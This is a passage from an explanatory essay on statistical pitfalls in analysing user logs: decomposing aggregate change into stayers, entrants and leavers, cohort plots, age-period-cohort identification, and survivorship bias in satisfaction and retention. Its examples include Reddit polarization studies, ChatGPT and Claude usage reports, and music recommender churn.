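Melitz and Polanec instead split the survivors' change into the change in the plain average, with every firm counted once, and the change in the covariance between a firm's size and its productivity. They interpret the second part as market share moving between firms. For the 750 stayers, this again gives −0.02 and 0.045, but the results match because everyone's personal share fell by the same amount. Suppose half the users send 90% of the messages, their personal share rises by 0.10, and nothing else changes. The average over messages rises by 0.09 and the plain average by 0.05. The remaining 0.04 would count as reallocation, although nobody's activity had changed. For user logs, it is therefore better to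 follow each user's weight. In Slovenia, reallocation accounted for 27% of the surviving firms' labour productivity gain between 1995 and 2000 by Melitz and Polanec's method, but 11 to 12% by the two older methods.

Averaging the weights over both months, as in the formula above, also gives some protection against counting errors. If a logging fault records automatic retries as extra work messages in month 2, every affected user seems to send more messages and a smaller share of personal ones, so the two errors are correlated. Foster and colleagues prefer initial weights because averaged weights put some of the reallocation into the within term, but they concede that averaging makes that term less sensitive to random error of this sort.

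### Reddit in 2016

Waller and Anderson used a split of this kind to study Reddit's swing towards the political extremes around the 2016 American election. Their data covered all 5.1 billion comments made by 34.7 million users between 2005 and 2018. From who commented where, and not what the comments said, they built a community embedding, a map that placed each of the 10,006 largest communities as a point in a 150-dimensional space so that communities with similar commenters were close together.

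Waller and Anderson built a left-right axis in this space by taking the difference between r/democrats and r/Conservative, having an algorithm find nine similar pairs, and averaging the ten differences. A community's partisan score is its position on that axis, in standard deviations from the average community. They hand-labelled 50 communities as left or right from their descriptions, and the scores correlated with those labels at 0.92. An axis built from r/hillaryclinton and r/The_Donald correlated with the first axis at only 0.55. Waller and Anderson attribute this to Trump's online supporters behaving differently from the older Republican base. That is a fair explanation, but the low correlation also means that what counts as "right-wing" on Reddit depends somewhat on the pair an analyst starts from.

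Each community has one score for the whole period, so the measure can show a commenter becoming more extreme only if she moves her comments to other communities. If a community and its members radicalised together, the measure would show no change in those members. Waller and Anderson acknowledge that they assume communities stay the same, and expect exceptions to be rare because most communities have a fixed topic.

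They then kept only comments in 553 explicitly political communities, and dropped the 11% of these comments whose authors were hidden because the comments had been deleted. Their platform-level measure is the average distance of a comment from the centre, in either direction. Each comment counts once, so users who comment more have more influence on the average. From 2012 to the end of 2015, the average stayed between 1.08 and 1.28 standard deviations, and it peaked at 1.86 in November 2016.

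For the user-level measure, Waller and Anderson took everyone with at least ten political comments in each of two months, computed each user's average distance in both months, and calculated the fraction who had moved outwards by at least one standard deviation. This fraction peaked at 11.3%. It covers only users who stayed, counts each of them once, and leaves out small moves. If every user had drifted outwards by half a standard deviation, the platform average would have risen by 0.5, most of the actual rise, and the fraction would have been zero. Waller and Anderson report that their results were robust to other thresholds, but a low fraction of big movers is still weaker evidence that individuals did not change than it first appears.

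Their best-known figure, the ratio of 2.17, comes from a third calculation. They sorted each year's political comments into those by new users, whose first political comment was less than twelve months old, and those by existing users. With n for the new users' share of comments, N for their average distance from the centre, E for the existing users' average, and C₀ for the average of all comments a year earlier, the change is

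n(N − C₀) + (1 − n)(E − C₀).

The change in 2016 was 2.17 times what it would have been if the new users had arrived at the 2015 average. This calculation alters only how extreme the new users were, and holds fixed how much they wrote and everything the existing users did. Existing users therefore account for 46% of the rise (1/2.17), and new users, who wrote 38% of the comments, account for 54%. The Methods section misprints the weight in the existing users' term, but the derivation below it is right.

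However, the benchmark is the previous year's overall average, which Foster and colleagues favour, so newcomers who merely matched the existing users of 2016 would still have received credit for part of the rise. We can work out how much from the published figures. Existing users wrote 62% of the comments and accounted for 46% of the rise, so without the newcomers the average would still have risen by about 74% (46/62) of the full amount. By Melitz and Polanec's benchmark, the newcomers therefore contributed about 26% of the rise, not 54%. The other 28 points come from newcomers being as extreme as existing users had become.

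Newcomers pushed the average up by either calculation, so the claim that the change was "disproportionately driven by new users" holds. But in the University of Toronto news story *Influx of right-wing users led to much greater Reddit polarization*, Anderson says of the new users that "they drove the majority of polarization during that period". That is true only if the 2015 average is the benchmark.

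The existing users' 46% compares the existing users of 2016 with everyone who commented in 2015, including those who then stopped, so it doesn't measure how much individuals changed either. If moderates were the ones who stopped, the existing users' average would have risen even if no individual had changed. In the invented chat service, the same formula gives existing users a contribution of 0.75 × (0.46 − 0.45) = +0.0075, although each of them fell by 0.02. The term mixes within-user change, departures and uneven activity, and separating them would require the 2015 averages for stayers and leavers.

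Waller and Anderson also ran the analysis separately for right-wing, left-wing and centrist communities. Between November 2015 and November 2016, the average distance of comments from the centre rose from 2.12 to 3.55 in right-wing communities. It barely changed in left-wing communities (1.60 to 1.57) or centrist ones (0.58 to 0.57). They conclude that the platform's shift came entirely from the right, which was the smallest of the three groups by volume. New users there were again much more extreme than earlier ones.

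Under Kitagawa's method, a rise of 1.43 in right-wing communities adds only about 0.3 to the platform average, because those communities had 22% of political comments over the whole period. The average actually rose by at least 0.58. The rest probably came from right-wing communities taking a larger share of all political comments during 2016. That is also a change in the mix of comments, and new users or existing users moving from the centre could have caused it.

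### Old accounts that are new to politics

The new users of 2016 included people with old accounts who had not commented on politics before. Waller and Anderson call them "new (and newly political) users" in *Quantifying social media's social structure*, their account for general readers. In the university's news story, Anderson describes them as users who "joined the site", though many may have joined years earlier.

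Suppose a football fan has commented since 2011 and writes 100 comments a year. In 2015, all of them are in non-political communities 0.3 from the centre. In 2016, she moves 20 of them to a political community 4.0 from the centre. If we count only political comments, she is a new arrival at 4.0, because she has no earlier political comments. She is a stayer if we count all her comments, and her average distance from the centre rises from 0.3 to 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 4.0 = 1.04.

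Each way of counting suits a different question. The sample of political comments is the natural one for asking whose comments made Reddit's political discussion more extreme. But it leaves out the football fan's earlier activity, which matters when asking whether Reddit itself pulls people to the fringes. Waller and Anderson saw this problem and looked for gateways, communities with a strongly partisan membership but no explicit politics, such as r/watchpeopledie. Of the users active in explicitly left-wing or right-wing communities in any month, at most 27% had earlier commented in a gateway on the left, and at most 27% in one on the right. Most therefore had not come through a gateway, though the test cannot detect a slower influence from ordinary communities.

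They also found no relation between the age of a user's account and how extreme the user's political comments were. This suggests that users who had just started commenting on politics resembled those who had just registered, but the finding covers all years together, and 2016 was unusual. A direct test would split the new users of 2016 by when they opened their accounts and calculate a separate entry term for each group.

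The same choice arises on a chat service when a measure covers only one kind of conversation. If an analyst tracks how anxious people's health questions are, a programmer who has used the assistant daily for two years enters her sample only when he first asks about a symptom. She should count him separately from people who have just signed up because, unlike them, he has earlier conversations in the log.

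## Following users by when they signed up

Splitting users into stayers, leavers and entrants compares two dates and requires a record of who left. A more common approach is to follow sign-up cohorts, which group users by the quarter or year in which they first used the service. Nobody can join an old cohort, so new arrivals can't change its average. The average can still change because members leave or because some become more active than others, and published claims about cohorts often overlook both possibilities.

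### Plotting by date and by tenure

To draw a cohort plot, the analyst groups users into cohorts by the date of their first use, then computes each cohort's monthly average over the members active that month. She plots these averages twice, once against the calendar date and once against tenure, the time since first use.

Events that reach all users at once are easiest to see in the calendar plot. If a service adds image generation in April, every cohort's line should jump in April, however long its members have been around. In the tenure plot, the same jump appears at month 3 for one cohort and month 15 for another, so it is easy to miss. Habits that people form in their first weeks appear at the same point for each cohort in the tenure plot, but at different dates in the calendar plot. If one cohort's line stays above the others in both plots, its members probably differed from the start.

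Both plots need the true date of first use, which a log may not contain. *Averaging Gone Wrong*, a study of Reddit by Barbosa, Cosley and colleagues, used data starting in October 2007, but Reddit opened in 2005. Some of the people who seemed to start in 2007 had already been there for two years, so the study left that cohort out of its cohort plots.

Wide cohorts can also create misleading trends. In the Reddit data, average posts per active user climbed steeply during each yearly cohort's first calendar year, especially in December. This is probably because beginners, who post little, keep joining the cohort until the year ends. Plotting by tenure removed most of the climb.

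The right-hand end of a tenure plot needs the most caution, because only the oldest cohorts have reached the longest tenures. A recent example is OpenAI's finding that people send 50% more messages a day six months after sign-up. OpenAI followed accounts created between 15 October 2025 and 1 May 2026 until the end of May. Only accounts created by the end of November can have a six-month figure, so it covers less than seven of the 28 weeks of sign-ups. It is also based only on messages sent between mid-March and the end of May 2026, so it includes any effects of changes to ChatGPT that spring. OpenAI sensibly compares each user's latest 28 days with the same user's first 28, but doesn't specify in the chart notes whether users who quit are counted as zero or excluded.

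### Reddit comments, 2007 to 2014

After removing deleted accounts and likely bots, Barbosa and colleagues were left with 1.17 billion comments and 114 million submissions, the posts that start a discussion. They grouped users by the year of their first post. The table shows each cohort's average comment length (presumably in characters) in each year. The last column also includes the 2007 cohort.

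| Year | 2008 cohort | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | All users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 198 | – | – | – | – | – | – | 204 |
| 2009 | 204 | 201 | – | – | – | – | – | 208 |
| 2010 | 204 | 189 | 184 | – | – | – | – | 193 |
| 2011 | 211 | 199 | 184 | 167 | – | – | – | 182 |
| 2012 | 221 | 212 | 197 | 173 | 167 | – | – | 178 |
| 2013 | 225 | 214 | 199 | 177 | 167 | 164 | – | 174 |
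| 2014 | 229 | 217 | 204 | 183 | 172 | 165 | 176 | 176 |

Between 2011 and 2013, the average comment length for all users fell from 182 to 174, but it rose in every cohort that had signed up by 2011. The 2008 cohort went from 211 to 225, and the 2011 cohort from 167 to 177. The overall average fell because the many users who joined in 2012 and 2013 wrote short comments. A manager who saw only the overall average might conclude that users were losing interest and try to get them to write more, even though existing users were already doing so.

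The overall average rose in 2009 and again in 2014, so Barbosa and colleagues slightly overstate the decline when they describe the average as falling over any fixed period. The newcomers of 2014 averaged 176, more than any of the three previous cohorts in their first year, so by then the pattern of each new cohort writing less than the last no longer held.

When Barbosa and colleagues plotted comment length by tenure, each cohort's line dropped sharply soon after people joined and then climbed for years. This drop is mostly invisible in the table's yearly figures, where only the 2009 cohort ever falls, from 201 to 189. The drop comes at the same tenure in cohorts that started years apart, so it is related to people's first months on Reddit, not to any particular date. It could mean that newcomers soon wrote shorter comments, or that those who wrote the longest ones soon left.

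To separate those possibilities, Barbosa and colleagues further divided each cohort by the time between a user's first and last post. Everyone in the group that lasted three to four years was still on Reddit in the second year, so users leaving for good cannot have changed that group's average that year.

The average number of posts per active user rose with tenure, both across all users and within cohorts, because the less active users left. When the cohorts were divided further by how long users stayed, the rise disappeared. Users who stayed for years had posted more than the others from the beginning, and their posting rate then held steady or slowly declined. Barbosa and colleagues compare this with an earlier study of Wikipedia, which concluded that its editors are "born, not made".

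Later cohorts in the study also settled at lower posting rates than earlier ones. Since only the early, busier cohorts reach the longest tenures, average posting rate plotted against tenure, with all cohorts pooled, would have risen somewhat even if nobody had left.

Comment length, by contrast, rose with tenure even within the divided cohorts, whether users stayed one year or four. The users who wrote the longest comments tended to leave soonest, which lowered the cohort averages, so the table probably understates how much the remaining users' comments grew.

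Barbosa and colleagues' last measure was the number of comments a user makes for each submission. It rose among long-lasting users, more than doubling in the first year for the 2008 and 2009 cohorts. Users who left early had started with fewer comments per submission, so their departure raised the average further. Departures on this one platform produced one rise, hid part of another and exaggerated a third, and it would not have been possible to tell which was which from the cohort lines alone.

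The check is weaker because it measures both activity and lifetime from the same posts. If a woman reads Reddit every day for three years but posts only twice, in March and July of the first year, her recorded lifetime is four months. Infrequent posters will therefore tend to be placed in the short-lived groups even if they never leave, which could account for part of the link between posting little and leaving early. It doesn't explain the flat lines of the long-lasting groups, which are the better evidence that people did not post more over time. But those lines cover only the months in which a user posted, and Barbosa and colleagues warn against applying their results to questions about all users.

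### Non-work messages on ChatGPT

The best-known cohort analysis of a chat assistant is in *How People Use ChatGPT*, which examines why the share of non-work messages rose from 53% to 73% in the year to June 2025. Chatterji and colleagues grouped users by the quarter in which they signed up and plotted each group's share against calendar time. Later cohorts had higher shares, and the share also rose within each cohort. They conclude that this change is "primarily due to changing usage within each cohort". David Deming, a co-author, has said that more than two thirds of the growth occurred within cohorts.

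The cohorts in this plot are cumulative. The first line covers everyone who had used ChatGPT by the end of June 2024, and each later line adds the people who arrived in the following quarter. This overlap makes the cohorts look more alike than they are. Suppose early users send 60% of messages, of which 68% are not for work, and newer users send the other 40%, of which 78% are not for work. The cumulative line for both groups is then at 72%, which is 4 points above the line for early users, although the two groups differ by 10 points. *How people use ChatGPT, for work and not* (2025), a post on an economics blog, describes the differences between cohorts as relatively small. That is a fair description of the lines, but people who joined at different times may differ a good deal more.

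A cumulative first cohort is well suited to measuring how much newer users raised the average. In June 2024 it contained every user, so its line starts at the overall 53%. The gap in June 2025 between its line and the line for all users is the amount by which people who arrived after June 2024 raised the average, which is Melitz and Polanec's entry term. Chatterji and colleagues report that the two lines track each other very closely, so the entry term must be small. If Deming's two thirds refers to this cohort, the cohort's own share rose by at least 13 of the 20 points, to 66% or more.

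The conclusion that new sign-ups do not explain most of the shift therefore looks sound, and it is notable because daily messages grew almost sixfold in the year. Chatterji and colleagues also found that the share of work messages fell among users of all ages, so an influx of students can't be the whole explanation either.

Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reports that the shift has continued, with OpenAI's figures showing a steady decline in work messages as a share of consumer use until December 2025. These later figures are less useful for telling whether existing users changed or new ones arrived, because OpenAI's public charts divide use by subscription plan, region, age and type of first name, but not by sign-up date.

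### Within a cohort is not within a user

Deming interprets the cohort result to mean that individual users' messages shift toward non-work topics the longer they stay. But a cohort's monthly average includes only the members active that month, and that group changes from month to month.

In the invented chat service, a cohort's average personal share rises even though the share of every user who stays falls. The first cohort is the 1,000 users of month 1, with an average of 0.45. A month later, 750 of them remain, with an average of 0.46. A cohort plot would show this line rising by 0.01, with the newcomers far above it at 0.72. An analyst would correctly report that newcomers account for most of the aggregate shift of 0.075, but might wrongly add that existing users had also shifted slightly toward personal use. The personal share of each of the 750 fell by 0.02, and the cohort's average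 rose only because the people who left had used the service mostly for work.

Following a cohort removes only the entry term from the earlier split, so the change in the cohort's average is the stayers' term plus the exit term, here −0.02 + 0.03.

The ChatGPT cohorts have the same gap and another one. The shares are calculated from messages, so uneven growth in activity can also raise a cohort's share.

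Suppose the first cohort's non-work share of messages rose from 0.53 to 0.66 and no individual's share changed. For departures alone to produce this rise, users who sent about 40% of the cohort's messages, two thirds of them for work, would have had to leave. Uneven activity alone could also produce it. If half of the messages in June 2024 came from users with a non-work share of 0.33 and half from users with a share of 0.73, the second group would have to end up sending almost five times as many messages as the first.

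Neither seems likely by itself, but smaller amounts of both could account for a good part of the 13 points, particularly since some programmers moved to coding tools outside ChatGPT while many other people found new uses for it at home. Many individuals probably did shift towards personal use, but the published figures don't show how many did or by how much.

Chatterji and colleagues also excluded deactivated and banned accounts. If they did this once, when they drew the sample, those users are missing from both June 2024 and June 2025, so their leaving cannot have raised the cohort's line. But the line then describes only people who kept their accounts. Users who kept their accounts but stopped writing still appear in the early months and not in the later ones, like the leavers in the invented service.

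Another chart from Chatterji and colleagues shows messages per weekly active user rising in every cohort. They attribute the rise to better models and to users slowly discovering what the assistant can do. Both explanations are plausible, but a similar line for Reddit rose because the less active users left. Splitting each ChatGPT cohort by how long its users stayed would show whether the same thing happened there.

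### Comparing old and new users on one date

Some studies have data from only one date, and compare people who signed up long ago with people who signed up recently. By June 2025, the non-work share of experienced ChatGPT users' messages had been rising all year, but later cohorts had higher non-work shares. An analyst with data from that month alone would have seen that experienced users sent relatively more work messages than beginners, and might have wrongly concluded that people move towards work as they gain experience.

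Anthropic compared Claude users by tenure in this way and found that the newest users had the most personal conversations. It also found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a conversation that Claude judged successful. The gap was 3 points when Anthropic compared conversations about the same narrow task, and 4 when it also controlled for the model, the country and the type of use. Anthropic suggests that people may be learning by doing, but acknowledges that early adopters may have been different from the start.

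Anthropic cannot distinguish between the two explanations by adding more controls like these. In a sample from February 2026, everyone with a year's tenure signed up in February 2025, so any effect of a year's experience is mixed with whatever was distinctive about the people who signed up then.

### Tenure, date and sign-up date

Data from many dates let the analyst watch several cohorts reach the same tenure at different times, but this helps less than one would hope. Demographers and epidemiologists have struggled for decades with the same difficulty in separating the effects of age, calendar year (the period) and year of birth (the cohort). Age equals the current year minus the year of birth, so none of the three can change while the other two stay fixed. Fosse and Winship (2019) write in *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data* that there is still little agreement on how to separate them,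 despite hundreds if not thousands of articles.

For users of a service, tenure equals the calendar date minus the sign-up date. Suppose the personal share follows three straight-line trends:

share = μ + τ × tenure + π × date + γ × sign-up date.

Adding any number s to both τ and γ and subtracting it from π changes the predicted share by s × (tenure + sign-up date − date). This is always zero, so the new slopes fit every observation exactly as well as the old ones.

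A small invented table makes this concrete. It gives the personal share for three cohorts of another service over three quarters.

| Signed up in | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter 1 | 50% | 53% | 56% |
| Quarter 2 | – | 54% | 57% |
| Quarter 3 | – | – | 58% |

The pattern resembles ChatGPT's. The share rises by 3 points a quarter within each cohort, and on any given date it is 1 point higher in each cohort than in the one before. At least three explanations fit all six numbers exactly.

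| Explanation | Each quarter of tenure | Each calendar quarter | Each later sign-up quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience has no effect | 0 | +3 | +1 |
| The calendar has no effect | +3 | 0 | +4 |
| Cohorts do not differ | −1 | +4 | 0 |

In the first row, something about the service or the world makes everyone's use more personal each quarter, and how long they have used the service has no effect. In the second, people's use becomes more personal the longer they use the service, and each wave of newcomers starts with more personal use than the last. In the third, experience moves people's use towards work, but changes in the service more than offset this. Deming's interpretation of the ChatGPT lines resembles the second row, and a learning interpretation of Anthropic's comparison resembles the third. Any other value of τ also fits, with π = 3 − τ and γ = 1 + τ.

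The choice of row changes the forecast for existing users. Suppose the company stopped changing the service and nothing outside it changed either. Existing users would stay where they are under the first row, become more personal by 3 points a quarter under the second, and become less personal by 1 point a quarter under the third.

Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. *Thinking Clearly About Age, Period, and Cohort Effects* stresses that it remains even when researchers follow the same individuals over time or observe the whole population. Following individuals does keep users' departures from affecting the tenure slope, but a person who has used a service for one more year has also lived through one more year of changes to it.

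### What the data do determine

Some combinations of the slopes are the same in every explanation. Following one cohort gives τ + π, which is 3 in the example. Comparing cohorts by tenure on a single date gives τ − γ, which is −1. Fosse and Winship point out that researchers often mistake either one for the effect of age itself.

The problem also doesn't affect straight-line forecasts. All three rows of the example give the same forecasts for quarter 4, with shares of 59%, 60% and 61% for the existing cohorts and 62% for that quarter's newcomers. A team that only wants to plan for next quarter's traffic can therefore ignore the problem as long as the trends continue.

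The data can also reveal bends and jumps in the three effects, because only their straight-line parts are interchangeable. A spike in every cohort in the same month is a calendar effect. The early drop in comment length on Reddit is a tenure effect, because it recurred at the same tenure in cohort after cohort. *Testing Persistence of Cohort Effects in the Epidemiology of Suicide* makes the same distinction with invented suicide rates. A steady rise could come from the period or the cohorts, but a model can identify a cohort that departs from the trend.

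### Assumptions that separate the trends

An analyst can estimate the separate effect of tenure only by adding an assumption from outside the data. The simplest assumption is that one of the three variables has no effect, so it can be left out of the regression. It is also the easiest assumption to make without noticing, since an analyst who plots everything against tenure has already left out at least one of the other two variables. Each row of the table of explanations comes from leaving out one variable.

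Other methods assume that two neighbouring groups are alike, which *The unrealized potential* describes as one of the standard solutions. In the example, this assumption is as strong as setting a whole effect to zero, though it sounds much milder. Assuming that the first two cohorts do not differ forces γ to be zero and gives a tenure slope of −1, while assuming that the first two quarters of tenure are alike gives a slope of 0.

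Autism research shows what can go wrong. *Time-to-event estimation of birth prevalence trends* describes a study that used a constraint to separate a real rise in autism from changes in diagnosis. A critic then pointed out that the method could just as easily have led to the opposite conclusion.

An analyst can instead require one effect to follow a particular curve, for example by assuming that the effect of tenure is large at first and then levels off. This separates the trends only because she chose the curve in advance, and a different curve can give a different answer. *Age-period-cohort analysis with a constant-relative-variation constraint* (Su and Lee, 2019) assumes that whichever of the period and cohort effects bends more also has the steeper slope. That may suit some diseases, but it would be a strange assumption for a chat service, where a burst of image requests after one product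 launch can bend the period effect sharply without indicating its long-run slope.

More technical methods make the assumption harder to see. The intrinsic estimator, for instance, in effect picks the solution whose coefficients are smallest overall. Applying that rule directly to the three slopes in the example gives a tenure slope of about +0.67, a calendar slope of +2.33 and a cohort slope of +1.67. Columbia Public Health's *Age-Period-Cohort Analysis* describes the constraint as less subjective than the alternatives. Fosse and Winship include the estimator among methods that often rest on untestable assumptions with "little or no theoretical basis". Their argument is stronger, because there is no reason to expect users' habits to produce small coefficients.

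Fosse and Winship instead recommend bounds, which need only rough assumptions about the sign or size of an effect. Suppose the analyst is confident that changes in the service didn't make people less personal (π is at least 0) and that later cohorts were not less personal than earlier ones (γ is at least 0). The tenure slope must then lie between −1 and +3, so she still doesn't know its sign. If she can also argue that π is at most 2 points a quarter, the range narrows to between +1 and +3, and she can conclude that experience makes people more personal on this service. Readers who disagree can see which assumption to dispute.

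The best support for such an assumption is a direct measurement of the supposed cause. If each wave of newcomers is more personal because fewer of them are programmers, a survey of occupations at sign-up should show the decline in programmers. If the cause is a series of new features, the company can measure their effect by withholding them from a random group of users. Without such evidence, it may be wiser not to estimate three separate effects. *The Anatomy of Cohort Analysis* (Fosse and Winship, 2023) returns to an idea from the demographer Norman Ryder, who preferred to compare the careers of whole cohorts. For a chat service, this would mean reporting that the people who joined in quarter 1 went from 50% to 56% in two quarters, while those who joined in quarter 3 started at 58%, and leaving open how much of either was due to experience.

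## How departures change the average of those who remain

When the users who leave a sign-up cohort differ from those who stay, their departures can make the cohort's average rise or fall steadily even if no individual user changes.

Suppose this time that none of the 1,000 original users of the invented chat service change their habits. Work-oriented users keep a personal share of 0.30, and casual users keep one of 0.60. Between months 1 and 2, 60% of the work-oriented users and 90% of the casual users stayed. If those retention rates hold every month, the cohort changes as follows.

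| Month | Work-oriented users | Casual users | Average personal share | Users who stay for the next month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 0.450 | 75% |
| 2 | 300 | 450 | 0.480 | 78% |
| 3 | 180 | 405 | 0.508 | 81% |
| 4 | 108 | 365 | 0.531 | 83% |
| 12 | 2 | 157 | 0.597 | 90% |

The average approaches 0.60 because by the end of the year almost everyone who remains is a casual user. On a cohort plot, this would look like a thousand people gradually losing interest in work.

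### The rule for survivors

Suppose the cohort contains several types of user. Users of type i have a fixed value xᵢ and leave at a constant rate hᵢ. If Nᵢ of them remain, their number falls at the rate hᵢNᵢ. The survivors' average is

m = ΣNᵢxᵢ / ΣNᵢ.

Differentiating this with respect to time gives

dm/dt = −(average of hx − average of h × average of x) = −Cov(x, h).

The average trait among the people who remain changes at a rate equal to minus the covariance between the trait and the rate of leaving. This covariance is positive when people with higher values of the trait tend to leave faster, and the average then falls. Both the average and the covariance are calculated over only the people who remain, so the covariance changes as the cohort shrinks.

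For monthly data, let r be a user's probability of staying for the next month and r̄ its average. The rule becomes

m₂ − m₁ = Cov(x, r) / r̄.

In month 1 of the example, every casual user is 0.15 above the average in both personal share and probability of staying, and every work-oriented user is 0.15 below in both. The covariance is therefore 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225, and dividing it by the average probability of staying, 0.75, gives the rise of 0.03. This calculation is the part of the Price equation that accounts for altered frequencies, written in different notation.

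A high rate of churn does not by itself change the average. If 75% of both types stayed, the cohort would lose just as many people in the first month, but its average would remain at 0.45. The average can shift more in a service that loses 2% of its users a month than in one that loses 20%, if the 2% are all of one type and the 20% are a fair cross-section.

The effect of sorting also fades as the survivors become more alike. Suppose every user's personal share falls by 0.02 a month, as it did for the stayers in the original example. The cohort's average still rises at first, from 0.450 to 0.460, 0.468 and 0.471, because departures raise it more than the individual declines lower it. After month 4 it falls, and by month 12 it is 0.377. An analyst with only the first quarter of data would get the direction of change wrong, while one with a full year would see the decline. For this reason,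 the later part of a cohort's line is often better evidence about individuals than the early part, provided that no new difference between leavers and stayers has appeared.

### Why retention rises with tenure

The probability of staying, r, is itself a trait, so the rule applies to it. With r in place of x, the covariance becomes the variance of r, which is never negative. So if each member's probability of staying is constant, the cohort's retention rate can only rise or stay level. In the table it rises from 75% to 78% to 81%, although no user became more likely to stay.

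James Vaupel and Anatoli Yashin made the general argument in 1985. Lerman retells their example of people released from prison, whose rate of return to prison falls over time. The rate would fall even if no one changed, as long as some former prisoners never reoffended and others were very likely to. The second group would go back to prison, leaving mostly the first group among those still free. Policy makers took the decline to mean that people commit fewer crimes as they get older.

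The marketing researchers Fader and Hardie (2007), in *How to Project Customer Retention*, applied the argument to subscriptions. They imagine that each customer tosses a coin at the end of every contract period and cancels if it comes up heads. A customer's probability of heads never changes, but it differs between customers. If those probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters α and β, the retention rate in period t is

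r(t) = (β + t − 1) / (α + β + t − 1).

The retention rate given by the formula rises with t for any values of α and β. Fader and Hardie fitted the model to seven years of renewals in two groups of customers at an unnamed subscription business. For the group called Regular, they found α = 0.704 and β = 1.182. The table compares the formula's retention rates with the actual ones, including the rate for year 12, which they did not use for fitting.

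| Year | Actual retention | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1% | 62.7% |
| 2 | 74.2% | 75.6% |
| 3 | 81.6% | 81.9% |
| 5 | 88.7% | 88.0% |
| 7 | 92.0% | 91.1% |
| 12 | 94.5% | 94.5% |

The model overestimated the number of customers remaining after 12 years by 2% in the Regular group and 4% in the High End group. An exponential curve fitted to the same seven years of Regular data underestimated the number of remaining Regular customers by 54%.

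These forecasts are impressive for a model with two parameters, but a retention curve alone can't show that sorting caused the rise. If every customer had the same probability of renewing, and it rose with experience from 63% to 74% to 82%, the observed retention rates would be the same. Fader and Hardie assume that individual customers' probabilities don't rise this way. The accurate forecasts make that assumption plausible but don't prove it.

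In *"How to Project Customer Retention" Revisited*, Fader, Hardie and colleagues (2018) let each customer's probability of leaving change with tenure. They conclude that individual customers are unlikely to be growing more loyal, even when a cohort's retention rises steadily. If individual probabilities of leaving change, they are more likely to rise than fall. In the chat service, for example, the cohort's retention still rises from 75% to 77% if every user's probability of staying drops by 0.01 after the first month.

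The later paper also shows a weakness in the simple formula. When Fader and colleagues fitted it to only four renewals, the parameters for Regular customers barely changed, but those for High End customers roughly doubled. With these values, the formula predicts that 31% of High End customers remain after 12 years, but 39% did. The formula can't produce a drop in the retention rate, and High End retention had dropped from 86.9% in the first year to 85.5% in the second.

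Both models need a recorded date of departure, so they would suit a paid subscription to an assistant but not its free version.

Retention figures are useful for studying preferences even without these models, because they limit how much sorting can have moved an average. If individual probabilities are constant, the rise in retention from one period to the next equals the variance of r divided by r̄. In the chat service, the rise of 0.03 multiplied by 0.75 gives a variance of 0.0225 and a standard deviation of 0.15. No covariance can exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so departures can move the survivors' average by at most

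SD(x) × SD(r) / r̄ = 0.15 × 0.15 / 0.75 = 0.03

in the first month. The example reaches this limit because personal share and the probability of staying are perfectly correlated. For Fader and Hardie's Regular customers, the rise from 63.1% to 74.2% implies a standard deviation of about 0.26 in the probability of renewing. First-year departures could therefore have moved the average of any fixed trait by up to 0.42 of its own standard deviation, which is a lot. The calculated limit is too low if individuals become more likely to leave, since this hides some of the differences between them.

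### Satisfaction that rises as unhappy users leave

Dissatisfied users tend to leave first, so average satisfaction can rise without anyone being better served. Suppose half the users of a service find 80% of its answers helpful, the other half find 40% helpful, and these rates don't change. Each month, 90% of the first group and 60% of the second stay. Counting each user once, the average rises from 60% to 64% after one month, 68% after two and 71% after three, by which time more than half the users have left.

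Making the service worse can raise the average faster. Suppose an update in month 2 lowers the second group's figure from 40% to 30%, and so annoys its members that only 30% of them remain to rate anything that month. The average is then

(450 × 0.80 + 150 × 0.30) / 600 = 0.675.

Without the update, average satisfaction would have been 0.64. The update helped nobody and drove away 150 people, but a team that judged it by average satisfaction would keep it.

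Departures can also lower average satisfaction on services that people leave once they have succeeded, such as a site for finding a job or a flat. The people who remain are disproportionately those still looking, so the average may fall even if the site works well. The direction of the bias depends on why people leave, which an analyst has to find out for each service.

### Listeners with unusual taste

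*Stay or Stray* (Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 410 million interactions from a large music recommendation platform and found evidence that leaving depends on taste. It classed listeners as niche-heavy if at least 70% of their interactions were with less popular items, and popular-heavy if at least 70% were with popular ones. It counted listeners as having left after 30 days without an interaction. Close to half of the niche-heavy listeners left, compared with a quarter of the popular-heavy ones.

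Suppose a platform starts with equal numbers of two types of listener, one choosing popular music 20% of the time and the other 80%. If half of the first type and a quarter of the second leave, the average share of popular music rises from 50% to 56%, although nobody has changed what they listen to. A difference of this size could badly distort a study of whether recommendations make people's taste more conventional.

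The 30-day rule may exaggerate the difference in departures if niche listeners visit less often. But users who left had also tended to click items lower in the recommended list. This suggests that the platform was ranking what they wanted too low, which would give them a reason to leave.

Once some niche listeners have left, the platform has less data about tastes like theirs and may serve the remaining ones even worse. Hashimoto and colleagues described this kind of feedback loop in 2018. A system trained to minimise its average error serves a minority poorly, some of the minority leave, and the next round of training gives even less weight to those who remain.

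Shashidhar and colleagues study a mathematical model in which users' tastes never change. A recommender guesses whether each visitor prefers popular or niche items. A correct guess makes users of that type more likely to visit, and a wrong one makes them less likely. The recommender continually adjusts to whoever visits, faster than users change how often they visit. If the two types are hard enough to tell apart and the share of users who prefer popular items is above a threshold, those users visit more and the niche users visit less. Under a further condition, the niche users eventually stop visiting entirely.

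In the baseline simulation, the threshold was a 35% share of popular users. The niche users disappeared when popular users made up half of the total, but both types stayed when popular users made up a quarter. The threshold can also change. In another simulation, it started at 53% while popular users made up 50%, and both types at first visited more often. The threshold then fell to 49%, and the niche users began to leave. Good retention in both groups at one point in time is therefore weak evidence that both will stay.

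When Shashidhar and colleagues fitted the model to the music platform's data, the simulated niche users again disengaged. They take this as concrete evidence that the model captures bias in real recommenders. The result shows that the logs are compatible with the loop, but the same difference in churn could arise if niche listeners were more restless, even if the recommender had never adapted to anyone. The model also rules out both types of user disengaging together, which often happens on real services.

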